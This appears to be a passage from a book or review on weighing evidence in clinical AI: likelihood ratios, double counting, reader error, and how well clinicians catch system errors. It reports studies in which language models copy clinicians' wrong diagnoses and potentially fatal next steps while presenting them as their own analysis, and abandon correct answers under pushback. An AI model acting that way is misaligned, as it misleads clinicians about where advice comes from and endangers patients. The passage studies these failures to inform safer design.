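If models are better at sums than at weights, one response is to put a formal calculation around the model. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, do this with ACTMED, a system that suggests which test to order next, as Pathfinder did for tissue features. It works in a loop:

1. The language model reads what is known about the patient and estimates the probability of the disease.
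2. For each available test, the model invents several results that this patient might plausibly have.
3. For each invented result, the model estimates what the probability would become.
4. The program measures how far each of those probabilities is from the current one and averages the distances for each test.
5. It recommends the test with the largest average, which can take cost into account. A clinician reviews the choice and performs the test, the real result joins the record, and the loop starts again.

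The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability is *p* now and would be *q* after the result, the divergence is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). It is zero if the result does not change the probability and grows as *q* moves away from *p*.

In the chest pain example, with a specificity of 90%, 18% of patients test positive and their probability of disease rises from 10% to 50%, a divergence of 0.51. The other 82% test negative and their probability falls to 1.2%, a divergence of 0.07. The weighted average is about 0.15. With the more realistic specificity of 80%, the average is 0.10. A system that uses an inflated accuracy figure will therefore order the test too often, as well as misinterpret its result.

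ACTMED stops when no remaining test seems likely to move the probability far enough toward the other side of 50%. The experiments used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and each patient could have three tests. On hepatitis C and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than the same model choosing tests by itself. It even beat the model when the latter had every result, possibly because irrelevant results were a distraction. The stopping rule cut the number of tests by nearly half with little or no loss of accuracy. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of ACTMED's choices and risk adjustments reasonable.

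The data covered only about 1,000 patients, and ACTMED does not yet take written imaging or pathology reports. A more basic limit for weighing results is that the formula chooses the test, but the language model still estimates the probability after each result, without using a published likelihood ratio. If it treats a positive stress test as GPT-4 did, ACTMED will order stress tests too readily and give their results too much weight. Reviewers who also tend to overestimate these probabilities may well find its adjustments reasonable.

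A developer could keep the loop and replace the estimates in steps 1 and 3 with local disease rates and measured ratios. The statistics can be simple, since *Counting Clues* (2025) reports that a lightweight probabilistic method can match a language model at choosing diagnoses.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correct ratios can still give a wrong answer if the same fact enters twice. Say that the chest pain patient's history has a likelihood ratio of 3 for ACS and his test result has a ratio of 9. Starting from odds of 1/9:

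- History and test, each counted once: 1/9 × 3 × 9 = 3, or 75%
- History counted twice: 1/9 × 3 × 9 × 3 = 9, or 90%

The second sum applies when the reader knows the history and lets it influence the reading. A cardiologist hears that the pain spread to the man's left arm, looks at a borderline tracing and writes "highly suspicious for ACS". Her phrase reflects both the history and the tracing, a combined ratio of 27. If the system treats the phrase as a description of the tracing alone and multiplies by 3 for the history, it counts the arm pain twice. A colleague could not point to an error in either step, because her opinion and the system's ratio for the history are both reasonable.

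A milder version of this problem can go unnoticed when the cardiologist reports only "positive." Because she knows the history, she calls more borderline tracings positive in patients like this one, whether or not they are ill. Suppose that her sensitivity in this group rises from 90% to 95%, while her false positive rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Her positive reading now has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and the correct probability of disease is 61%. A system that still uses the old likelihood ratio of 9 will report 75%.

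Asking the reader for the finding instead of her impression is a better way to limit this than hiding the history from her. Hiding it would prevent the problem, but it would also remove facts she needs, such as the age and sex that set the threshold for ST elevation. The patient's arm pain can influence a report of "ST elevation of 2.2 mm in V2 and V3" much less than a report of "suspicious for ACS." The reader can also record on the form what she knew. If she had the full history, the system should use a ratio measured in readers who also had it and among patients with similar histories.

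Software can count the same test result twice, even with no human reader involved. One troponin result may appear in the laboratory feed, the emergency note and the admission note, and a program that multiplies ratios must treat these as one result. Language models have no explicit safeguard against double-counting. Feng and colleagues added either a repeated fact or irrelevant text to a case, neither of which gave the model new information. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

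A model's own earlier answer can also influence its estimate. Zeng and Zhang compared Qwen3-8B's risk estimates from the patient's current data alone with those it made when it could also see its previous assessment. Seeing the previous assessment raised the estimated risk by 9.5 percentage points on average. It moved the estimate further from the actual outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%. Because an earlier assessment can carry real information, the researchers also tested made-up earlier figures while keeping the patient's data fixed. Changing the earlier figure from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points.

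Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at this task to begin with, but average error also rose in the seven other open models tested. Instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem. A system that follows a patient over several days should therefore recalculate from the original findings each time, without its old conclusions in the input.

### Does deferring to the clinician prevent overestimation?

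The evidence does not support deferring to a clinician as a way to avoid giving a test result too much weight, although designers sometimes present it as the cautious choice when a system is unsure. Suppose a system defers on the pneumonia case to one of the practitioners in Morgan's survey. After a positive X-ray, she will probably estimate a 95% chance of pneumonia, where the evidence supports 46% to 65%. GPT-4 also estimated 95%, so deferral would not improve the estimate. In the breast cancer case, deferral would replace GPT-4's estimate of 8% with one of 50%.

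Clinicians do contribute knowledge about the patient and the test, which is different from skill at turning a result into a probability. Some of them saw that the man with bacteria in his urine had no infection, and at a bedside they notice far more than a written case contains.

A clinician can report what a test shows and leave a system to compute what the finding implies, because these are separate tasks. In the pneumonia case, the radiologist reports a new shadow in the lower right lung without having to state a probability. The system works from that report instead of the X-ray. It starts from a pretest probability of 33%, near the middle of the evidence range, and applies the measured likelihood ratio of 2.6. This raises the odds from 0.5 to 1.3, a probability of 56%.

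The pretest probability should come from the records of similar patients at the same hospital where possible. If the physician enters her own estimate instead, any overestimate will carry through to the system's result. If she knows something that isn't in the records, such as that the patient looks much sicker than his numbers, she can enter it as a finding, with its own likelihood ratio if anyone has measured one, or override the result and give her reason.

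Signal-based systems need the same separation, although the pretest probability is harder to see. If half the patients in a network's training data had the disease, the network starts from a probability of 50%. If it then reports 90% for a new patient, the odds have risen from 1 to 9, so the signal contributed a likelihood ratio of 9. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 1/9, and the same ratio raises the probability to 50%. This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups of patients. A buyer cannot make it without knowing how common the disease was in the training data.

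Computed weights can also be wrong, because the system may use a likelihood ratio from a study that overstated the test's accuracy, or the test itself may have been misread. But a wrong ratio is easier to find and fix than a clinician's habit. After a few hundred cases, the hospital can take the patients to whom the system gave about a 50% chance of ACS and count how many had it. If only a third did, either the ratio or the starting probability is too high, and the hospital can correct it for every future patient. The count has to include patients whom the doctors sent home, or verification bias will distort the hospital's own figures.

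### When an overestimate changes the decision

A wrong probability harms a patient only if it leads to a different action. In decision theory, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is what treatment does to someone without the disease and benefit is what it does for someone with it. Suppose the correct probability is 33% but the system reports 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so doctors should treat at either probability. If the benefit is only one and a half times the harm, the threshold is 40%, and the overestimate leads doctors to treat a patient they should not treat.

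Language models are unreliable at this step as well. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on labelling 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. The researchers told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, with ratios of up to 20 to 1. They could recover each patient's risk from inside the models about as accurately as ordinary statistical methods predict it, but the models' labels did not follow the stated ratios. The researchers tried three wordings with each model, and only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly in both directions.

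The treatment threshold is therefore better kept outside the model, as an explicit setting that the hospital chooses and can inspect. Clinicians can debate whether to treat at a probability of 10% or 40%, and their experience is more useful for that than for multiplying odds.

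## Guarding against a wrong reading

A sound starting probability and a well-measured likelihood ratio still give a wrong answer if the clinician misread the test. Software usually treats a reading as fact once someone has entered it. It is safer for the software to account for the clinician's error rate separately from the test's.

### What a fallible reader does to the likelihood ratio

Suppose that a certain ECG finding is present in 90% of people with ACS and 10% of people without it. If the system knew for certain that the finding was there, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and a pretest probability of 10% would rise to 50%. But the system knows only that a physician reported the finding. Say that she reports it in 80% of tracings where it is present and in 10% of tracings where it is absent. Some of her reports are then correct and some are mistaken:

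- Reports among people with ACS: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.73
- Reports among people without ACS: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17
- Likelihood ratio of a report: 0.73 / 0.17 = 4.3
- Post-test odds: 1/9 × 4.3 = 0.48
- Post-test probability: 0.48 / 1.48 = 32%

The physician's mistakes therefore lower the probability of ACS after a positive report from 50% to 32%. If she reports that the finding is absent, the probability is 3.5%, compared with 1.2% if its absence were certain.

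Her error rates also limit how informative the test can be, however good the ECG machine is. Even if the finding occurred in everyone with ACS and in nobody else, her report of it would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.80 / 0.10 = 8.

If the hospital uses the test to rule ACS in, her false reports matter more than her misses. Halving the false reports raises the likelihood ratio of a positive report from 4.3 to 5.8, but halving the misses raises it only to 4.6. Misses matter more for ruling ACS out, because halving them lowers the probability of ACS after a negative report from 3.5% to 2.4%, while halving the false reports hardly changes it.

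This correction applies only if the ratio of 9 describes the finding itself. Most published ratios already include the errors of the study's readers, and correcting them would count those errors twice. The correction is useful when the ratio comes from an expert panel and the system's users will be less skilled. It also assumes that the physician's error rates are the same in patients with and without the disease, an assumption that fails if the patient's history influences what the physician reports.

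### When a model absorbs the clinician's opinion

A program that multiplies likelihood ratios gives a reading the weight its designer chose. A language model receives the reading as text, often mixed with the physician's opinion and plans, and nobody sets how much weight each part gets.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a clinician's opinion affects a model's answers. They tested 21 variants of 8 models, such as GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's next steps and list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct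 diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

With the expert's input, all 21 variants included the correct diagnosis in their own lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading input, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, with losses ranging from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to practically none for Gemini 3 Pro.

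Part of the 20.4-point gain comes from the model repeating the expert's diagnoses rather than from good collaboration. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve its score by copying the list without reasoning any better. One sign of copying is that the model named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when it had not seen them and in 93.5% when it had. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues say that they cannot separate copying from better reasoning, and that no study can do so if the model sees a list containing the answer.

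The test that produced the 5.4-point loss was probably a mild test of the danger, since the misleading list left out the right diagnosis but did not argue for a wrong one.

Lopez and colleagues call this behavior content steering. The model adopts diagnoses or plans from the clinician that it would not have produced alone and presents them as its own analysis. They measure it by running the same case with and without the clinician's list and counting how many more items the model's list shares with the clinician's when the model has seen it. Content steering hides the source of the idea from the physician, whereas open agreement, such as "you are right, this is pericarditis", makes it visible. A simple instruction does not prevent content steering, which occurred in this study even though the prompt told the models to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

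When a model repeats a physician's own diagnosis, she may take it for a second opinion. In another part of the study, a scripted clinician argued for a different diagnosis after the model had chosen its final one. GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis in 100% of the runs where it had been wrong, and to a plausible wrong one in 97% of the runs where it had been right. If its agreement were used as a test of whether the physician is right, the likelihood ratio would be roughly 1.03, so agreement would be almost no evidence that she is. GPT-5 with reasoning switched to the right diagnosis in about 27% of the runs where it had been wrong and to a wrong one in about 6% of the runs where it had been right. That gives a ratio of roughly 4, but it also means the model rejected nearly three-quarters of the valid corrections.

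The steering also affects which treatments and tests the models recommend. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps by the harm they could do to the patient. The table shows how many of them the models repeated, averaged over the 21 variants.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
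| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most models repeated the more dangerous steps less often, though GPT-4o still repeated 77.8% of those that could kill the patient.

How the software describes an adviser can also affect a model's accuracy. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases and let each model reach a diagnosis, then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbors with no medical training. Neither version added new facts about the patient. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' version, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. On one set of exam cases, the medical model MedGemma-27B was right 60.3% of the time after hearing from the neighbors and 25.7% after hearing from the clinicians. The two versions also differed in other wording, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini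 and changed only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 71.8% with the neighbors and 64.9% with the clinicians.

A buyer can repeat the basic experiment on a current model in a day by running the same cases with no opinion, a correct opinion and a wrong one.

### Remedies for content steering

**Independent analysis first.** The model produces its list from the findings alone, and the software saves that list before the physician enters her opinion. This protects the saved list as long as it stays on the screen unchanged, but it does not protect anything the model writes afterwards. GPT-4o had already given a diagnosis when the scripted clinician persuaded it to abandon the right answer, and so had the models in the study by Fang and colleagues. A designer should therefore let the physician compare the two lists herself instead of asking the model to merge them.

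**Stated uncertainty.** Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". They tested this on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading input had cut the share of GPT-5 runs that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement reversed that drop. All three models kept the benefit of expert input. The statement was less effective at stopping GPT-5 from repeating steps that could cause severe harm or death, and the model still repeated many of them.

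Since the statement did not make good advice worse, the software could add it to every clinician's input by default. If the software added it only when a clinician expressed doubt, the model would get no warning when a clinician was confident but wrong.

**Keeping only recurring steps.** The software runs the same case 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. The last column of the table shows the share that gets through. For steps that could cause death, the share falls from 32.1% to 5.3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, since a clinician who ran the model once would not see every harmful step that appears in any of the 20 runs. The filter also kept only 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps, and it cannot remove an error that the model copies every time. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than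 half of its runs.

More reasoning made some models less vulnerable to misleading input. Such input lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern.

### Adding the raw result

These remedies don't help if the finding is wrong, as when the physician misses the man's ST elevation. A mixed system could detect the conflict between the ECG and the physician's reading, but MedGemma-27B rarely changed its answer when researchers swapped the X-ray and kept the original report.

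Stronger general models have the same weakness. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with text from the patient's record alongside each image. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite result, accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. A model that ignored the image would have scored 17%. Replacing the image instead lowered each model's accuracy by only one percentage point. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) found the same dependence on text in six open models, with eye scans as well as chest X-rays.

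It is better to have a program interpret the image without seeing the physician's words, and then compare its answer with hers. How well this works depends on the program. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time when given only the image. Suppose the physician is right 90% of the time and her errors are independent of the program's. She and GPT-5 would disagree on 36% of images, and she would be right in more than four out of five of those disagreements. Staff would soon learn to ignore warnings about them. If a specialized network was also right 90% of the time, it would disagree with her on 18% of images and be right in half of those cases.

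### Learning what clinicians already suspect

A system can also depend on clinicians' judgment even when nobody enters that judgment directly. Hospitals train many prediction models on their electronic records, which show what clinicians did as well as patients' conditions. For example, a physician who orders a troponin test suspects a heart attack, and a model can learn to use the order as a sign of one before any result exists.

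In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of these tests, simply having an order for the test was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years. Of the 174 tests for which they could compare the timing of the order with the result, the timing predicted survival better in 118.

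Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call such entries clinician-initiated data, a category that includes orders for non-routine tests but not their results. They trained a network on 42.9 million hospital stays using basic facts about the patient and hospital and the first day's billing charges, with no test results or vital signs. On the scale from the hip X-ray study, where guessing scores 50%, the network scored 89% at predicting deaths in the hospital. A published model that used full medical records had scored 95%, although at different hospitals. Most of what a model learns from a full record may therefore be available from the list of what clinicians chose to do.

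A score that rises when a physician orders a test is harmless if the hospital only wants to forecast how many beds it will need, but it is a problem if the physician uses it to decide whether she has missed something. She orders a troponin test because she is worried, the score rises because she ordered it, and the higher score seems to confirm her worry. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that the score may stay high even after the result comes back normal.

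The opposite case may be more dangerous. If the physician does not suspect the disease, she orders no test, the software finds nothing alarming in the record, and its "low risk" rating supports her mistake. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, call this an awareness deadlock. They quote the developers of a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who replaced every missing value with −9,999. Blood lactate tends to rise in sepsis, so a patient whose physician had not thought to measure it was given an impossibly low, and therefore reassuring, value.

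Sepsis software also shows how much this dependence can inflate accuracy. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested a model from the records company Epic, which many US hospitals use, on 77,582 hospital stays. On the same scale, the model scored 87% when the researchers counted every prediction up to discharge, and 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 47%, no better than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis.

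The dependence can be reduced. Epic released the second version of its model in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. It scored between 82% and 92% before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 80% and 90% when the researchers used only predictions made before the first relevant order. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

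The diagnoses a model trains on can carry the same bias as its inputs, because medical records list only the diseases somebody recognized. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) used data from UK Biobank, a large study of volunteers, to look for people with unrecorded conditions such as diabetes and anemia. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer of these people than models trained on blood tests taken when the volunteers enrolled.

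The usual checks for leakage, in which a model sees information from the future, will not detect any of this. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the order really was in the record when the model made its prediction. They suggest asking where each input came from and whether it will exist when clinicians most need help. A buyer can ask the vendor how accurate the model's predictions are before the first relevant order, as Kamran and colleagues measured. That accuracy can change after installation, because staff may order tests differently once they have the software, and an order will then no longer mean what it meant in the training data.

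### What the input form should ask for

Prasad and colleagues tried asking the same few objective questions about every patient, a remedy that also suits a reading-based system. A sepsis model that used only age, sex and vital signs from the first assessment scored 77%. Adding three yes-or-no questions and a note of any major chronic illness raised the score to 83%. Researchers answered the questions from the patients' notes, so the test did not show whether busy nurses would answer them equally well.

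For the man with chest pain, a form built on this principle might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | ST elevation, 2.2 mm, in V2 and V3 | Uses it in the calculation |
| **Confidence** | Definite, possible, absent or cannot judge | Chooses the likelihood ratio |
| **Recording quality** | Clean, or the fault and the leads affected | Lowers the ratio or requests a new tracing |
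| **Reader** | Emergency resident, knew the history, had not seen the machine's interpretation | Chooses the error rates |
| **Impression** | "Suspicious for ACS" | Stores it and keeps it out of the calculation |

The form should ask for findings first and the impression last, and an empty field must never be read as "normal". A language model should not receive the impression until the software has saved the model's own list. The form should also ask about findings that would count against the suspected disease, since specialists tend to report the ones that confirm it. For example, asking about all 12 ECG leads helps to distinguish a heart attack from inflammation of the sac around the heart, which usually raises the ST segment in most leads.

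**Stated confidence** is useful only if the hospital has measured how accurate reports are at each confidence level. Suppose the physician from the earlier example writes "definite" for 60% of the tracings where the finding is present and 2% of those where it is absent, and "possible" for 20% and 8%. Her overall error rates are the same as before, but a "definite" report has a likelihood ratio of 6.9 and raises the probability of ACS from 10% to 44%, while a "possible" report has a ratio of 2.0 and raises it to 18%. Without the confidence field, either report would have raised it to 32%. If she were equally accurate whichever word she used, the field would add no information and the designer could remove it.

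**Recording quality** should have its own field because a poor tracing changes the physician's error rates. If a wandering baseline means that she detects a finding in only 60% of the tracings that have it and reports it in 25% of those that don't, the same report of "ST elevation" raises the probability to just 18%. The ECG machine can fill in the filter setting and noise level automatically, and the physician adds any fault she noticed at the bedside.

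The system can fill in **who read the test** from the login, which saves typing. A program that multiplies ratios should use this entry to look up error rates. A language model should not see it, because the models in the study by Fang and colleagues gave up a correct diagnosis much more readily when the wrong advice came from clinicians.

Estimating a separate error rate for each physician takes more cases than most hospitals will check. If a physician wrongly reports the finding in 2 of 20 normal tracings, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and the likelihood ratio of her reports anywhere from about 8 down to 2. One rate for each group of readers, such as emergency residents or cardiologists, is more stable.

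## Measuring whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Even a system with sound likelihood ratios and a good input form will produce some wrong outputs. Hospitals often rely on a reviewing clinician to catch them, and they can measure how well she does it.

### Two rates

The **catch rate** is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. The **spoil rate** is the share of its right outputs that she overturns.

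Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewers correct 40 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 40%. They also overturn 45 of the 900 correct ones, a spoil rate of 5%.

| | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output (100) | 60 errors remain | 40 errors corrected |
| Right output (900) | 855 stay right | 45 new errors |

That leaves 105 errors, five more than with no review. The spoil rate is small, but it applies to nine times as many outputs as the catch rate does. Review reduces errors only if the ratio of the catch rate to the spoil rate is greater than the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. Here those ratios are 8 and 9.

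Review is less likely to reduce total errors when the system is more accurate. If a new version is wrong in only 2% of 1,000 cases, the same reviewers miss 12 of the 20 errors and change 49 of the 980 correct outputs to wrong ones, which raises the total from 20 errors to 61. A hospital therefore has to remeasure both rates when the vendor improves the product.

The arithmetic is the same as for a diagnostic test, with an override as a positive result for "the system is wrong". The sensitivity is 40% and the specificity is 95%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. The starting odds that the system is wrong are 1/9, so the probability that an overridden output was wrong is 47%.

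Counting all errors equally can mislead. If the 40 corrected outputs were missed heart attacks and the 45 new errors each led only to an extra troponin test, the review was well worth doing. A hospital should therefore count dangerous errors separately.

Researchers often use narrower rates than the catch rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that counts only the cases where a person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness. When both are right or both are wrong, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Excluding those cases makes sense for studying reliance, but a hospital needs the broader catch rate because an error that the clinician and the system share still reaches the patient.

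### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

The override rate, the share of all outputs that clinicians change, is easy to take from a software log. A vendor may present a low one as evidence that the system is accurate. But it could also mean that clinicians accept whatever appears on the screen. These two invented hospitals have the same override rate:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Hospital A | Hospital B |
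|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 18 | 15 |
| Right outputs overturned | 2 | 5 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| **Errors left after review** | **4** | **90** |

To tell the hospitals apart, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong. A high override rate, like the one for ECG reports at the Los Angeles hospital, is no easier to interpret.

### Trials with flawed advice

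The most direct test is to give clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a test, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

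Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. Half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group were also unaltered, so each flawed recommendation that a physician read probably did more harm than the averages suggest.

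The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough protection against flawed advice. Because it had no group working without ChatGPT, it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. The trial also supports FDA's concern about automation bias. It does not support the claim that urgency makes the bias worse, because these physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. Each rating was the average from three language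 models of different families. The group that saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

This is encouraging, but the remedy may work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers inserted these errors by hand, so other models had a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT itself gets something wrong, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give it a green light.

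#### Better physicians, worse answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Because they first answered alone, we can work out both rates.

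Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. As a test of AI assistance, this is a clear success, though some of the gain may have come from reconsidering their answers.

As a test of review, the same data look quite different. The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and right in 644:

| | CORA wrong (92) | CORA right (644) |
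|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 31 | 577 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 61 | 67 |

The catch rate was 34% and the spoil rate was 10%. The physicians were more accurate with CORA than without it, but they still made 128 errors, compared with the 92 they would have made by accepting CORA's answer every time.

In 44 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and the final answer was never right. In the other 48, the physician's first answer was right, and the physician kept it 31 times. Even if the physicians had kept every correct first answer, they would have caught only about half of CORA's errors.

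Physicians were much more likely to give way to CORA's wrong answer when they thought a cited passage supported it. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a passage about the right disease can make an answer look proven even when the passage doesn't prove it. However, the numbers are small, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

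#### The form of the advice

How the software presents its answer can affect both rates. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms, with its real mistakes left in. The table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right, and when both were wrong.

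| Form of the advice | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 90% | 31% |
| Ranked list of five, with reasons | 88% | 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The ranked list of five diagnoses brought no clear benefit. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses not on it. FDA's recommendation criterion favors lists over single answers, so a format that helps a company avoid device regulation could make the system's errors harder to catch.

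That conclusion needs more evidence. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a bare diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step, and these were not always the same cases. Because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, one analysis compared only the cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still found a significant advantage.

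Explanations do not help everyone. DHInsights reports on a skin lesion study in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good, and the AI easily swayed laypeople when it sounded confident.

### Earlier experiments

This problem predates language models. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues tested medical residents on ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. The residents were more accurate overall when they could see the interpretation, but when it was wrong, they were about twice as likely to give the same wrong reading if they had seen it.

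*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table's last column applies the measured rates to 100 mammograms where 30% of the suggestions are also wrong, so accepting every suggestion would give 30 errors.

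| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

Only the very experienced group improved on the AI's suggestions, and only slightly. The AI was imaginary and the researchers had deliberately built up trust in it, so the figures are a reason for caution but can't be used as estimates for any real product.

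Two other experiments from 2023 found clinicians making opposite mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues (summarized in *AI Consilium*, 2026) found that recommendations from a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the model's decisions did not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions, so the predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Like the dermatology study, these experiments show that clinicians can follow a system too readily and still reject too many of its good answers.

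In 2024 Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomized 50 US physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians who had it mostly did not make use of that advantage.

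The same year, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do well when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and badly when the AI was better.

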